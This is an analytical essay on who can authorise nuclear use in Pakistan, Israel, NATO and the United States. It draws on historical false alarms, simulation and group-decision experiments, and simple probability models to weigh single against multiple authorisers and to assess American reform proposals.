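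Several accounts go further than the amendment's text. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, wrote that the legislation strengthened Munir's control over the "strategic command structure" and secured his dominance for a decade or more. Abbasi's *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure* correctly reported that the Chief of Defence Forces would become a member of the Authority, but Munir already had a seat as army chief. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says he will have full command over the Strategic Plans Division. This is plausible, since the division used to work under the joint chiefs' chairman, whose place he has taken. But the amendment does not mention the division, and running this secretariat is different from having the right to order a launch.

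A second law, which parliament passed the same day, gives more support to the claim that one general is in control. The *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026*, in The Gazette of Pakistan (2026), gives the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of all the armed forces and makes him responsible for it to the federal government. Mathrubhumi points out that the former chairman mainly coordinated the services and did not command them. The new Act also overrides any conflicting law, so a lawyer might argue that Munir's command extends to the nuclear units and displaces the Authority's. That would be an odd reading, because the Act does not mention nuclear weapons, and parliament would have had no reason to update the Authority's membership that day if it meant to take away the Authority's main power.

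The changes therefore keep the prime minister as chair and give no general the right to order a launch alone. They have a much greater effect on who could cause or stop a launch in practice. One officer now commands the forces that would carry out the order, advises the prime minister on all military matters and has chosen the head of the strategic command. He could probably stop a launch he opposed, and he might get one he wanted, because a prime minister would find it hard to resist him. Chatham House notes that removing the Chief of Defence Forces requires a two-thirds majority in parliament, while a simple majority can remove a prime minister.

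The parliamentary debate does little to clarify what the government intended. Opposition members complained that they had not received the bills, and one of their leaders asked for two or three days to read them. The law minister replied that the bills were on members' tablets, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026). The opposition walked out and the vote went ahead.

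### Israel

Almost everything written about Israel's procedure for authorising nuclear use is inference or comes from unnamed sources, but the law on going to war is public. Israel's Basic Law requires a government decision to start a war, though it also permits military action necessary to defend the state. The defence minister has authority over the armed forces on behalf of the government, and the prime minister has no personal authority over them. Most defence decisions go to a security cabinet of about seven to ten ministers.

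Lewis and Tertrais write that Israel's arrangements for nuclear use date from 1967 and require the prime minister to give the order and at least one other person, probably the defence minister, to be involved. They could not tell whether this second person authorises the order or only authenticates it. The American journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that the prime minister, the defence minister and the army chief all had to agree, and that the head of the air force was added later. He also described three keys. Nobody has confirmed his account, and it may already have been out of date when he published it.

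If the defence minister is the second authoriser, a prime minister who also holds that post would fill both roles unless somebody else stepped in. Israeli prime ministers have fairly often held both posts, as Benjamin Netanyahu did when Lewis and Tertrais were writing. Israel may well have a rule for this, since the situation is common, but it has not published one.

### NATO's shared bombs

NATO owns no nuclear weapons. The United States keeps B61 nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and some of the host countries train their own pilots to drop them. Analysts usually name Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as hosts and estimate that they hold around 100 bombs in total, though the governments rarely discuss the details. American personnel guard the bombs in peacetime, and each has a lock that needs an enabling code.

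A strike by a host country's aircraft would involve three decisions. The American president would have to authorise the use of the bomb, because it is an American weapon and the United States controls the code. The allies would consult in the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every NATO member except France. The host government would have to send its aircraft and crew.

NATO's February 2022 fact sheet on nuclear sharing says a nuclear mission can go ahead only after "explicit political approval" by the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The group works by consensus, so on this wording any member could block a mission. The fact sheet presumably mentions the prime minister because Britain assigns its own nuclear submarines to NATO's defence.

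The NATO allies can refuse to take part in a nuclear strike and can stop it from being a NATO operation, but they cannot prevent the United States from carrying one out. In its 1962 guidelines, NATO promised consultation only if time and circumstances allowed, and no American law requires the president to get the allies' approval. Without it, a president could still use American aircraft, submarines or land-based missiles.

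The host government's position is stronger because its consent is also physically necessary. If the German chancellor refuses, German pilots do not take off. Germany cannot act alone either, because an American president must first release the bombs. NATO therefore has true multi-step authorisation for this one combination of American bomb and allied aircraft, between governments that do not appoint or dismiss each other. They are more reliably independent of each other than India's ministers or Pakistan's generals. The process is slow, but speed matters less here than for missiles in silos, because crews have to load the aircraft and fly them to the target.

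In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and join this NATO mission. Once it does, the prime minister will still have sole authority over the missiles on British submarines, but will need the American president's agreement before a British pilot can drop a B61.

### A council that must agree and a council that advises

These bodies differ in what happens when the leader wants to launch and most of the other members do not. In India, the prime minister can go ahead if the 2017 doctrine is accurate, which would make the Political Council an advisory body. China's commission may also be advisory, since its chairman has overall responsibility for its work. In Pakistan, the order fails if Kidwai described the rule correctly, but it may go through if the chairman's "final vote" means the last word. In NATO, a host country that refuses keeps its own aircraft on the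 ground.

Less attention goes to the opposite disagreement, in which the prime minister wants to wait and the others want to launch. The prime minister can prevent a launch if the rule requires unanimity or leaves the decision to the chair, but not if a majority decides. On Kidwai's account, four Pakistani officers and one minister could lawfully decide on nuclear use over the objections of the prime minister and three other ministers. Requiring several people to take part makes a launch less likely only if the rule gives objections more weight than votes in favour.

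An advisory council can still be useful, because its members can ask awkward questions and a leader may hesitate to overrule colleagues. But a leader in a hurry can shorten the meeting or hold it without the member most likely to object, and the order may still be valid. If the council's members must agree, leaving one out should invalidate the order, provided the rules specify who must attend. Neither India nor Pakistan has published a quorum.

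## What crises and experiments show about one decider and several

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody has seen a council or a second authoriser stop a leader who had decided to launch. The nearest evidence comes from six incidents between 1962 and 2021 and from experiments in which students, policy professionals and members of the public made similar choices.

### The officers of B-59

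On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships hunting the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were low, the air was very hot and the crew could not contact Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky lost his temper, thought war might already have started, and ordered an officer to get the torpedo ready. He then talked to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

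B-59 is the best historical example of multi-step authorisation preventing nuclear use if the popular version is right that all three officers had to agree to a launch and Arkhipov alone refused. But Orlov described a consultation, not a vote. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines on the mission, remembered an admiral telling the captains that they could use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull or if Moscow ordered it. He did not mention needing anyone else's consent. Formally, the captains seem to have needed permission from Moscow. In a 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with flares and gunfire that the captain could have taken for an attack.

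If Moscow's permission was necessary, none of the three men could authorise firing, though they were able to fire. If Ketov remembered correctly, Savitsky had a kind of predelegated authority, but the condition for using it had not been met because the hull was intact. In either case, it probably helped that a calm officer of similar standing was close enough to talk to the captain. Arkhipov was on B-59 only because he was the brigade's chief of staff and had to travel on one of the boats. A formal right to refuse would have made his objection more dependable, but the evidence that he had one is weak.

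### Alarms that stopped below the leader

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without President Jimmy Carter on board. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Nobody had asked Carter for a decision, so Borger's (2021) claim in *'15 minutes to save the world'* that the world came within minutes of nuclear war that day is too strong.

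A well-known story about the November 1979 alarm is probably about the false alarm of June 1980. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is said to have learned by telephone at three in the morning that 220 missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. He was about to call the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The 1979 alarm came in the middle of the morning, Washington time, while the 1980 one, caused by a faulty computer chip, came at night. If the story is accurate, the 1980 alarm came much closer to reaching the president than the 1979 one did.

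No one refused an order in either case. The officers advised on whether the warning was real, and because they said it was not, the question of who had authority to launch never came up. They could give this advice because they had a second source of information that the fault had not affected.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information. He was on duty at a Soviet satellite-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983 when the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

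Petrov could neither order a launch nor veto one. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, argues in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (2023) that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting five missiles to his commander. She may be right that most officers would have passed the warning on, but it would then have gone to the General Staff, and only after that to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. They would have seen only five missiles, and radar would not have confirmed them. A wrong report from Petrov would have removed one safeguard and left others to check the warning under much more pressure, at a time when relations with the United States were very bad and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner only a few weeks earlier.

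The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995 is the only one of these false alarms known to have reached a leader. Norway launched it to study the northern lights, and on radar it looked somewhat like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews. The Cheget, the president's terminal in the Russian command network, was switched on, and Boris Yeltsin followed the rocket's flight while talking to senior military officials. It soon became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

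Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his terminal for the first time, which suggests the alarm was serious, though he may also have wanted to show that the system worked. The alarm involved a single rocket at a time of fairly good relations with the United States, so he had strong reasons to wait. As far as anyone knows, he never wanted to launch, so it did not matter whether the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff could have blocked him, and the case provides little evidence about the value of such a veto.

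### Officials who were worried about the president

In 1974 and 2021, senior officials feared that an American president might order a nuclear attack, although there was no warning of an incoming one. People who object to sole authority usually have this situation in mind.

By the summer of 1974 Richard Nixon was close to resigning over the Watergate scandal. Knight-Boyle lists his heavy drinking and erratic behaviour among the reasons people have worried about presidents' reliability. He had also told a group of congressmen, in November 1973 according to Lewis and Tertrais, that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, recalled years later that he had told military commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out any nuclear order from Nixon.

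No written instruction is known, and it is unclear exactly whom Schlesinger told. If the commanders had done as he asked, he and Kissinger would have become authorisers in practice, and either could have stopped a launch. Neither had this power in law, and the secretary of state is not in the military chain of command. The president could also have bypassed them by calling a duty officer at the Pentagon who might never have heard of Schlesinger's request.

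Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did something similar on 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had phoned him to ask what would stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. According to the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, Milley then called in senior officers from the Pentagon's command centre, went through the launch procedure with them, told them that he was part of it, and asked each of them to confirm that they had understood.

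Milley's defenders say he only reminded officers of the existing rules, while his critics say he put himself between the president and the forces. Both descriptions are possible because the chairman normally helps to authenticate an order but does not approve it. If Trump had called the command centre and refused to wait for Milley, the officer on duty would have had to choose between obeying a lawful order and keeping a promise to the chairman.

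Neither Nixon nor Trump is known to have tried to order a strike, so nobody can tell whether these arrangements would have worked. The arrangements do show that two very senior officials did not think the formal procedure was enough. Both officials tried to add a person to it and relied on officers being willing to delay.

### Why six survivals prove little

No one clearly used a formal right to block a launch in any of the six incidents, though someone may have on B-59. Officers below the political leadership resolved the incidents of 1962, 1979 and 1983. Yeltsin waited in 1995, and there was no launch order to block in 1974 or 2021.

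Weiner criticises the reading of this history in which cooler heads always prevail and nuclear deterrence "fails safe". Following the French scholar Benoît Pelopidas, she attributes much of the record to luck. The incidents cannot settle whether informal checks work, because everyone who studies them lives in a world where none of them ended in nuclear war. Six incidents are also a very small sample. A system that failed in a quarter of such incidents would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of getting through six without a failure.

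The six incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, since all are American, Soviet or Russian. This is partly because those countries have had the most alerts and partly because more information has come from their archives and retired officers. We have no comparable accounts from a Pakistani or Indian council. Stories with a single hero are more likely to become famous than ones in which a routine procedure caught a mistake, so the record probably exaggerates how much depends on people like Petrov.

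### One president and a countdown

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can put many people through the same crisis and record the failures too. In the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that Weiner designed with the physicist Moritz Kütt, each participant plays the US president during a missile warning. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security ran the study from September to December 2021, with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The study consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations.

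Borger, a journalist, went through it himself. He began behind the desk in the Oval Office, with the television news on and the national security adviser running late. A siren sounded, and an officer took him by lift to an underground situation room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, with high confidence that they were heading for the American mainland, probably the missile silos in the north-west. They would kill about 2 million Americans. Meanwhile, a secret service officer was talking to him about evacuation. It took him a few minutes to remember that he was the commander-in-chief and could have the siren turned off.

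A general then appeared on a screen and told him to watch the clock, which showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds. If he had not decided by zero, the United States would lose all its land-based missiles. A military aide put three options in front of him:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited counterforce | Missile silos, main submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
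| Full-scale counterforce | A wider attack on Russia's forces | 10 to 25 million |
| Largest option | Also the leadership and industries that sustain the war | 30 to 45 million |

None of the three options was to wait, although the simulation allowed this if the president thought of it. Borger asked whether a cyber attack might have caused the warning, and his aides could not rule it out. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first warheads had landed and confirmed the attack.

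Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants had chosen one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond". Riles gives a lower figure in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later podcast interview with Weiner, saying that two-thirds launched. The difference may come from counting different groups, or from how the researchers classified people who delayed, as Borger did. Neither account gives the number of participants, so the two-thirds figure is best treated as rough. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards in *Nuclear Biscuit*, with a release date of December 2025, which should let other researchers check the figure.

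The interviews may be more informative than the percentage. Participants told the researchers that they wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and Weiner thinks some picked an option just to end the experience. She also told Riles that people fall back on language they have learned and try to protect military assets before human lives, which is roughly what the general on the screen had asked them to do.

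The study supports the claim that many people will launch on an uncertain warning if those around them present it as urgent. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security goes further, concluding that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. But launching is not necessarily irrational in this scenario, since participants never learn whether the attack is real, and American planning includes the option of launching missiles before their silos are destroyed. The results also depend heavily on the script. One aide asks the president how he could face the country if he did not respond, and a simulation with an aide who urged patience might have produced fewer launches.

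Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit knew that nobody would die, and they had not spent years in high office. Their inexperience matters less than it seems, because the researchers found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. A real president might be hardly better prepared than a policy professional in Washington. The study is more seriously limited for comparing systems of authority, because every participant decided alone. It shows how one decider can go wrong, but it could not measure the effect of a second authoriser.

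Part of the problem may be the list of options presented, which has little to do with the number of deciders. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner gave some people an explicit option not to launch. More of them chose restraint than in the group that saw only strikes with different death tolls. The increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths, and who apparently wanted a fourth option but would not have thought to ask for it.

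Other surveys found that extra strike options can instead push people towards striking. In an earlier study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 56 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on Iran that would kill 100,000 civilians and save 20,000 American troops, and 48 per cent still approved when it would kill 2 million. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues showed people both strikes together, along with the choice not to strike. More people chose the smaller strike, including many who would otherwise have chosen none, because it looked moderate beside the larger one.

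These surveys asked the public about a hypothetical war, without a countdown, and people may answer differently when nothing depends on their answers. But the effect is familiar from consumer research, and there is no obvious reason presidents would be immune. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" listed on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. A president could order that change without giving up any authority. Adding a second authoriser who reads the same page would not remove the effect.

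### Whether groups are less hawkish

Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested whether people make less hawkish decisions together than alone. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports three large experiments comparing individuals with two kinds of group. In hierarchical groups one member had the final say, and in horizontal groups the members decided as equals. The first kind resembles a leader with advisers, and the second a council that decides together.

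The experiments dealt with three biases that can make conflict more likely:

- *Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.
- The *intentionality bias* is the tendency to see harm as deliberate, even when it may be a side effect or an accident.
- *Risk seeking in the domain of losses* means gambling to avoid a certain loss. Many people who are told that 400 of 600 people will certainly die prefer a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The expected number of deaths is 400 in both cases.

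The general in the Nuclear Biscuit presents the decision this way, telling the president that waiting means certain loss of the missile force.

Groups were as biased as individuals, and neither structure reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne said the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea, and that they may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction.

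This seriously weakens the argument that a council is wiser simply because it has more members. If most people in the room mistake an accident for an attack, discussion may only reinforce the mistake. The participants were not cabinet ministers or generals and did not have years of experience working together, so real groups could do better or worse. Ministers have more experience, but their careers depend on the person chairing the meeting.

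However, a group can be just as biased on average as an individual and still launch less often, if the rules let any one member stop a launch. Suppose two people would each launch two-thirds of the time, the share Riles reports for the simulation. If they decided independently and both had to agree, they would launch in four cases out of nine, or 44 per cent. If they shared the same bias and always made the same choice, the figure would stay at 67 per cent. Real pairs would probably fall somewhere in between, and the experiments with groups do not show where. Kertzer and colleagues treat disagreement as a risk of diverse groups, but in a system that requires everyone's consent, disagreement would prevent a launch, including one the leader had good reasons to order.

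The three biases also concern how people judge an adversary and take risks, which was only part of the problem in the false alarms. Petrov and the officers in Colorado had to work out whether the missiles existed. Groups can be better than individuals at questions of fact. In a large American forecasting tournament in the 2010s, people working in teams predicted world events more accurately than people working alone. But the teams had days or weeks to look things up and correct each other, and could draw on many different sources. A president's advisers on a conference call would have a few minutes and would mostly be looking at the same warning data.

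## The case for requiring more than one authoriser, and the case against

The argument for a second authoriser has four premises: a single leader can make a mistake or be unfit to decide, another person with the power to refuse would catch some of those mistakes, there is usually time to ask that person, and an enemy would not see the delay as a chance to attack. Defenders of sole authority mostly dispute the last two. The claim that a second person would catch mistakes deserves more scrutiny, because it holds only if the two people tend to make different mistakes.

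### Whether one leader is a danger

Defenders of the American system argue that a check already exists, since officers would question a senseless order and refuse an illegal one. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, asks why, in that case, governments do not make the check formal. He argues that they should either decide who ought to have a veto or say plainly that nobody should. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the air force later discharged him. Wellerstein accepts that an officer in a missile silo should not make that judgement, but this means someone more senior has to make it.

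Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University think a formal check would also protect the president's authority. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), they describe two opposite failures. A president might order a first strike without proper thought and the military might comply, or a president might have good reasons for the order and officers might refuse because it looked strange. Relying on officers to disobey bad orders makes both problems worse, because nobody knows in advance which orders they will obey.

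Much of the public argument is about a president who suddenly goes mad. Wellerstein dislikes this scenario because mental illness is often subtle and methodical, and because a sane president can also overreact in a crisis or listen to belligerent advisers.

The best objection to this first premise is that the leader may be the most cautious person involved. Wellerstein notes that presidents several times resisted more aggressive military advice during the Cold War, at least through the 1960s. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* credits the present protocol with keeping launch authority out of the military's hands. But a second authoriser can be a civilian, and someone who can only refuse cannot force a launch, however hawkish they are. The objection is much stronger against majority voting, which Pakistan may use.

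### What a second judgement is worth

In a simple model, requiring more authorisers lowers the chance of launching on a false alarm but raises the chance of failing to respond to a real attack. Suppose each authoriser wrongly approves a launch on a false alarm with probability p, and wrongly refuses to respond to a real attack with probability q. If n people must all agree, and their errors are independent, the chance of launching on a false alarm is pⁿ and the chance of failing to respond to a real attack is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

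The table uses p = 10 per cent and q = 5 per cent. These inputs are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Who must approve | Launches on a false alarm | Failures to respond to a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| Two people, both agreeing | 1% | 9.8% |
| Three people, all agreeing | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| The leader and at least one of two others | 1.9% | 5.2% |
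| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

When everyone must agree, each extra person cuts false launches by a factor of ten but adds almost five percentage points to the failure rate. Requiring two out of three people to agree produces fewer false launches and fewer failures than relying on one person, for any error rates below one half. But it also lets two people launch over the leader's objection. Wellerstein believes Russia may have such a rule, though he does not know whether one of the two votes must be the president's.

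Requiring approval from the leader and either of two colleagues avoids that problem. It cuts false launches by four-fifths and hardly changes the number of failures, because one colleague can be wrong or out of reach without blocking the order. None of the main American proposals takes this form.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied the same trade-off in organisations that accept or reject projects. In their model, how many members should have to approve depends partly on how error-prone the members are and partly on this ratio:

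β = (1 − α)z₂ / αz₁

Here α is the share of projects that are good, z₁ is the gain from accepting a good one and z₂ is the loss from accepting a bad one. A launch order is like a project that is good if the attack is real and bad if the alarm is false. If β is above one, and members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, the best rule requires at least a majority to accept. The invented inputs meet the condition on errors, so the result applies to them if β is above one.

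Suppose nine out of ten alarms that reach the leader are false, and a wrongful launch is exactly as bad as a failure to respond, so that β is 9. Over 1,000 such alarms, one decider would make about 95 errors in total. Requiring any two of three people to agree would reduce the total to about 26, requiring both of two people to agree would reduce it to about 19, and requiring all of three to agree would reduce it to about 15. Adding a fourth person with a veto would raise the total back to about 19, because there are hardly any false launches left to prevent. But if real attacks were more than about twice as common as false alarms, one decider would make fewer errors than two who must agree.

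All the known alarms have been false, which favours a strict rule. A wrong refusal is also arguably less serious than a wrong launch, because authorisers who refuse can reconsider an hour later, when they know whether warheads have landed, but nobody can recall a missile. The chance to reconsider is less useful to a state whose weapons or leaders might not survive that hour.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that all the members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement of the facts. That assumption fits a false alarm fairly well, but it fits a decision to use nuclear weapons first much less well, because two authorisers with the same information may disagree about what is worth a nuclear war. If one of them refuses for that reason, the refusal is not an error that more information would correct.

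### Why checks can fail together

The model gives three people a very low combined error rate because it multiplies their individual rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about adding guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways extra safeguards can backfire. Each could also affect authorisers.

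With a *common-mode error*, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose each authoriser still approves 10 per cent of false alarms, but half of those errors come from warning data so convincing that they would fool anyone. Three people who must all agree would then launch on about 5 per cent of false alarms, instead of the 0.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The third person would add very little safety beyond the first two, while still making it harder to respond to a real attack. An AI assessment that all of them rely on could cause such an error.

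*Social shirking* means that people take less care because they expect someone else to catch the mistake. If this led two authorisers to each approve 32 per cent of false alarms, the pair would launch in response to a false alarm about as often as one careful person. Wellerstein also warns that small groups are more prone to groupthink and that in large ones nobody may feel responsible.

*Overcompensation* means taking bigger risks because the system seems safer. A leader might order a strike more readily if a colleague had to approve it, or a government might keep more missiles on alert because it trusted the second authoriser to stop a mistake. The model leaves this out because it holds p constant however many people are involved.

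The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from other settings. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated managers adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A guard among dozens can easily assume that a colleague is watching, but a vice president asked to approve a nuclear strike would probably feel responsible. Shared information is the more serious problem for authorisers because it can mislead even careful people.

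Authorisers can also make the same error out of loyalty to the president, so the Union of Concerned Scientists recommends including at least one whom the president cannot replace. Wellerstein adds that one person must not hold two posts that are meant to check each other. He says Israel may have solved this by giving the second role to another minister when the prime minister is also the defence minister.

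### First use and a reported attack

A president considering first use usually has time to telephone a second person and explain the reasons, because no missiles are incoming. There may still be some urgency, for instance if an enemy is about to move its launchers. Lewis and Tertrais see no need for the same procedure in all circumstances. They think a fully disarming surprise attack is so improbable for most countries that states could change rules designed for such an attack, and that a deliberative process might suit every nuclear-armed state.

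Finding time to consult is harder when sensors report a large attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that most American nuclear weapons are on submarines, which are almost invulnerable at sea and could retaliate hours or days later. On this view, the president can take time to consult even if that means losing the land-based missiles. But even if the submarines survive, the people who must approve their use, or the links between them, might not. A smaller attack, such as one North Korea could carry out, would leave the weapons and most of the government intact.

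Greg Weaver, the former Pentagon planner, told Knight-Boyle that losing the land-based missiles would matter most if a surprise attack caught US forces in their everyday state. In a crisis, the United States would already have put bombers on alert and sent more submarines to sea, so many more of its weapons would survive. That weakens the case for a hasty launch when tension is high. Knight-Boyle replies that these preparations might alarm the enemy and increase the risk of an accident.

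Talking also takes time. Sah and Stiglitz note that it matters whether a committee's members can all hear one another. If three people each need a minute to explain their view, a conference call takes three minutes. If they can speak only in pairs, each has to explain it twice, and the discussion takes six minutes. Either would fit into the seven minutes a president has in Blair's timeline, if the others were already on the line.

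Other reforms would allow more time for the decision instead of adding people to it. William Perry and Tom Collina want to take the land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart once turned off, and that two countries with missiles off alert might race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Dumbacher describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would order retaliation at once but schedule it for later. A second authoriser would be particularly useful here because they could cancel the strike if no warheads had landed by then. Dumbacher expects the armed forces to reject the idea because of its effect on deterrence and on allies.

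Wellerstein takes the argument for speed most seriously for countries such as India and Pakistan. A rule requiring more than one authoriser can allow for short warning times by letting one person decide if the others cannot be reached. But communications are most likely to fail in the confusion of a crisis, so the second authoriser might be unreachable when the leader most needed one. A leader who wanted to avoid the check might also make little effort to reach anyone.

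### Whether a slower decision still deters

Supporters of sole authority worry that an enemy might attack if it thought the authorisers would disagree or arrive too late. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that potential adversaries regard collective systems as less credible. In *Pressing the Button* (2019), the two went further, writing that they had found no such evidence and concluding that requiring an American president to consult would have little downside.

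This finding is useful but weak. Governments rarely publish what they think of an enemy's launch procedure, so evidence of doubt would be hard to find even if doubt existed. The sample is also small. Pakistan's rivals may think that the army would decide whatever the council's rules, and an enemy of NATO knows that the United States, Britain and France can each act alone. No known case shows whether an enemy became bolder after a country switched from one authoriser to several.

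The arithmetic is a better reason to doubt that deterrence would collapse. With the invented inputs, going from one authoriser to three lowers the chance of a response to a real attack from 95 to about 86 per cent. An attacker would be reckless to risk its cities on a 14 per cent chance of no response, especially since authorisers who refused at first might change their minds after the first explosions. But this assumes that refusals happen at random, and an enemy could try to cause one by killing an authoriser, jamming a telephone link, or launching an attack so limited that reasonable people would disagree about how to respond.

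Wellerstein suggests that a return to sole authority under fixed conditions would remove the reward for killing an authoriser. That seems right for retaliation. Threats to use nuclear weapons first are easier to undermine, because they work only if others believe the president would carry them out. Dumbacher reports that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to keep threatening nuclear use against enemies who inflict extreme damage on them. A second authoriser would probably worry these allies more than it would encourage an attack on the United States.

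### The American proposals

Reformers in the United States disagree about which mistake they most want to prevent, and their proposals differ accordingly.

| Proposal | Who must approve or be heard | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Markey and Lieu | Congress must approve | First use |
| Bill by Peters | Defence secretary must certify to Congress that the order is valid and legal | First use |
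| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary must certify that the order is valid, and attorney general that it is legal | Any use except under enemy attack |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | Vice president and speaker of the House must consent | Any use, unless they cannot be reached in time |
| Lewis and Tertrais | Vice president, defence secretary and chairman of the Joint Chiefs must have a chance to advise | Any use, if time and circumstances permit |

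Most of these proposals would not protect against a false alarm. A false alarm looks like an enemy attack to the people in the command centre, and the two bills and Betts and Waxman's plan all suspend their requirement in an enemy attack. According to *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, the bills then before Congress would have let a president launch without congressional authorisation after determining that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack. A mistaken president could make that determination in good faith. The first-use proposals are therefore aimed at rash or unjustified orders, and the risk of false alarms is not an argument for them.

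**A declaration by Congress.** In 1972 Senator William Fulbright proposed an amendment to the War Powers Resolution that would have limited first use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*. The same year, Representative Ron Dellums introduced a bill that would have required Congress to authorise any first use. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, then head of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested instead that first use require approval from a majority of a committee of congressional leaders.

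Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu argue that a nuclear first strike is "an obvious act of war" and therefore a matter for Congress. The 2017 version of their bill required a declaration of war that expressly authorised the strike. Wellerstein doubts that anyone backing such bills expects Congress ever to authorise a first strike, and regards the bills as no-first-use policies in disguise. A public debate about whether to strike a country could also provoke the crisis it was meant to prevent. He also has the opposite worry, because members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president.

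Bruce Blair raised another difficulty in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, which is that a war might last for years and a president might make a terrible decision long after Congress had declared it. Requiring express authorisation only partly solves this, because Congress could give a broad authorisation at the start and have no say over the particular strike.

Betts and Waxman propose that two officials certify an order to use nuclear weapons. The defence secretary would confirm that it came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Either could name a designee, so one person's absence would be less likely to block an order. The plan would also guard against a false order from a hacker or a rogue aide. Representative Scott Peters's bill gives both jobs to the defence secretary.

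Certification may not stop a terrible order, because the order may be legal. The attorney general might find it hard to refuse a strike that military lawyers had already cleared, and both officials owe their jobs to the president. The strength of the check depends heavily on the test they must apply. In the version Blair described, the attorney general would also have to certify that no alternative would be enough to remove the threat. The attorney general would then come close to judging whether the strike is wise, and would have a real veto.

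Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, then of the Union of Concerned Scientists, proposed that the president should need the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, the vice president and the speaker of the House. The president cannot dismiss either of them, and the speaker may belong to the other party. Gronlund and Wright wrote about the subject again after the attack on the Capitol, in *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use — but Need More*.

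This is the only proposal in the table that adds a veto when sensors report an attack, so the false-alarm figures for three people apply only to it. Those figures also show its drawback: all three people have to be right about a real attack. The other authorisers would also be the president's successors, so killing them would disrupt both the decision and the succession. The rule allowing the president to act alone if the others are unreachable is essential.

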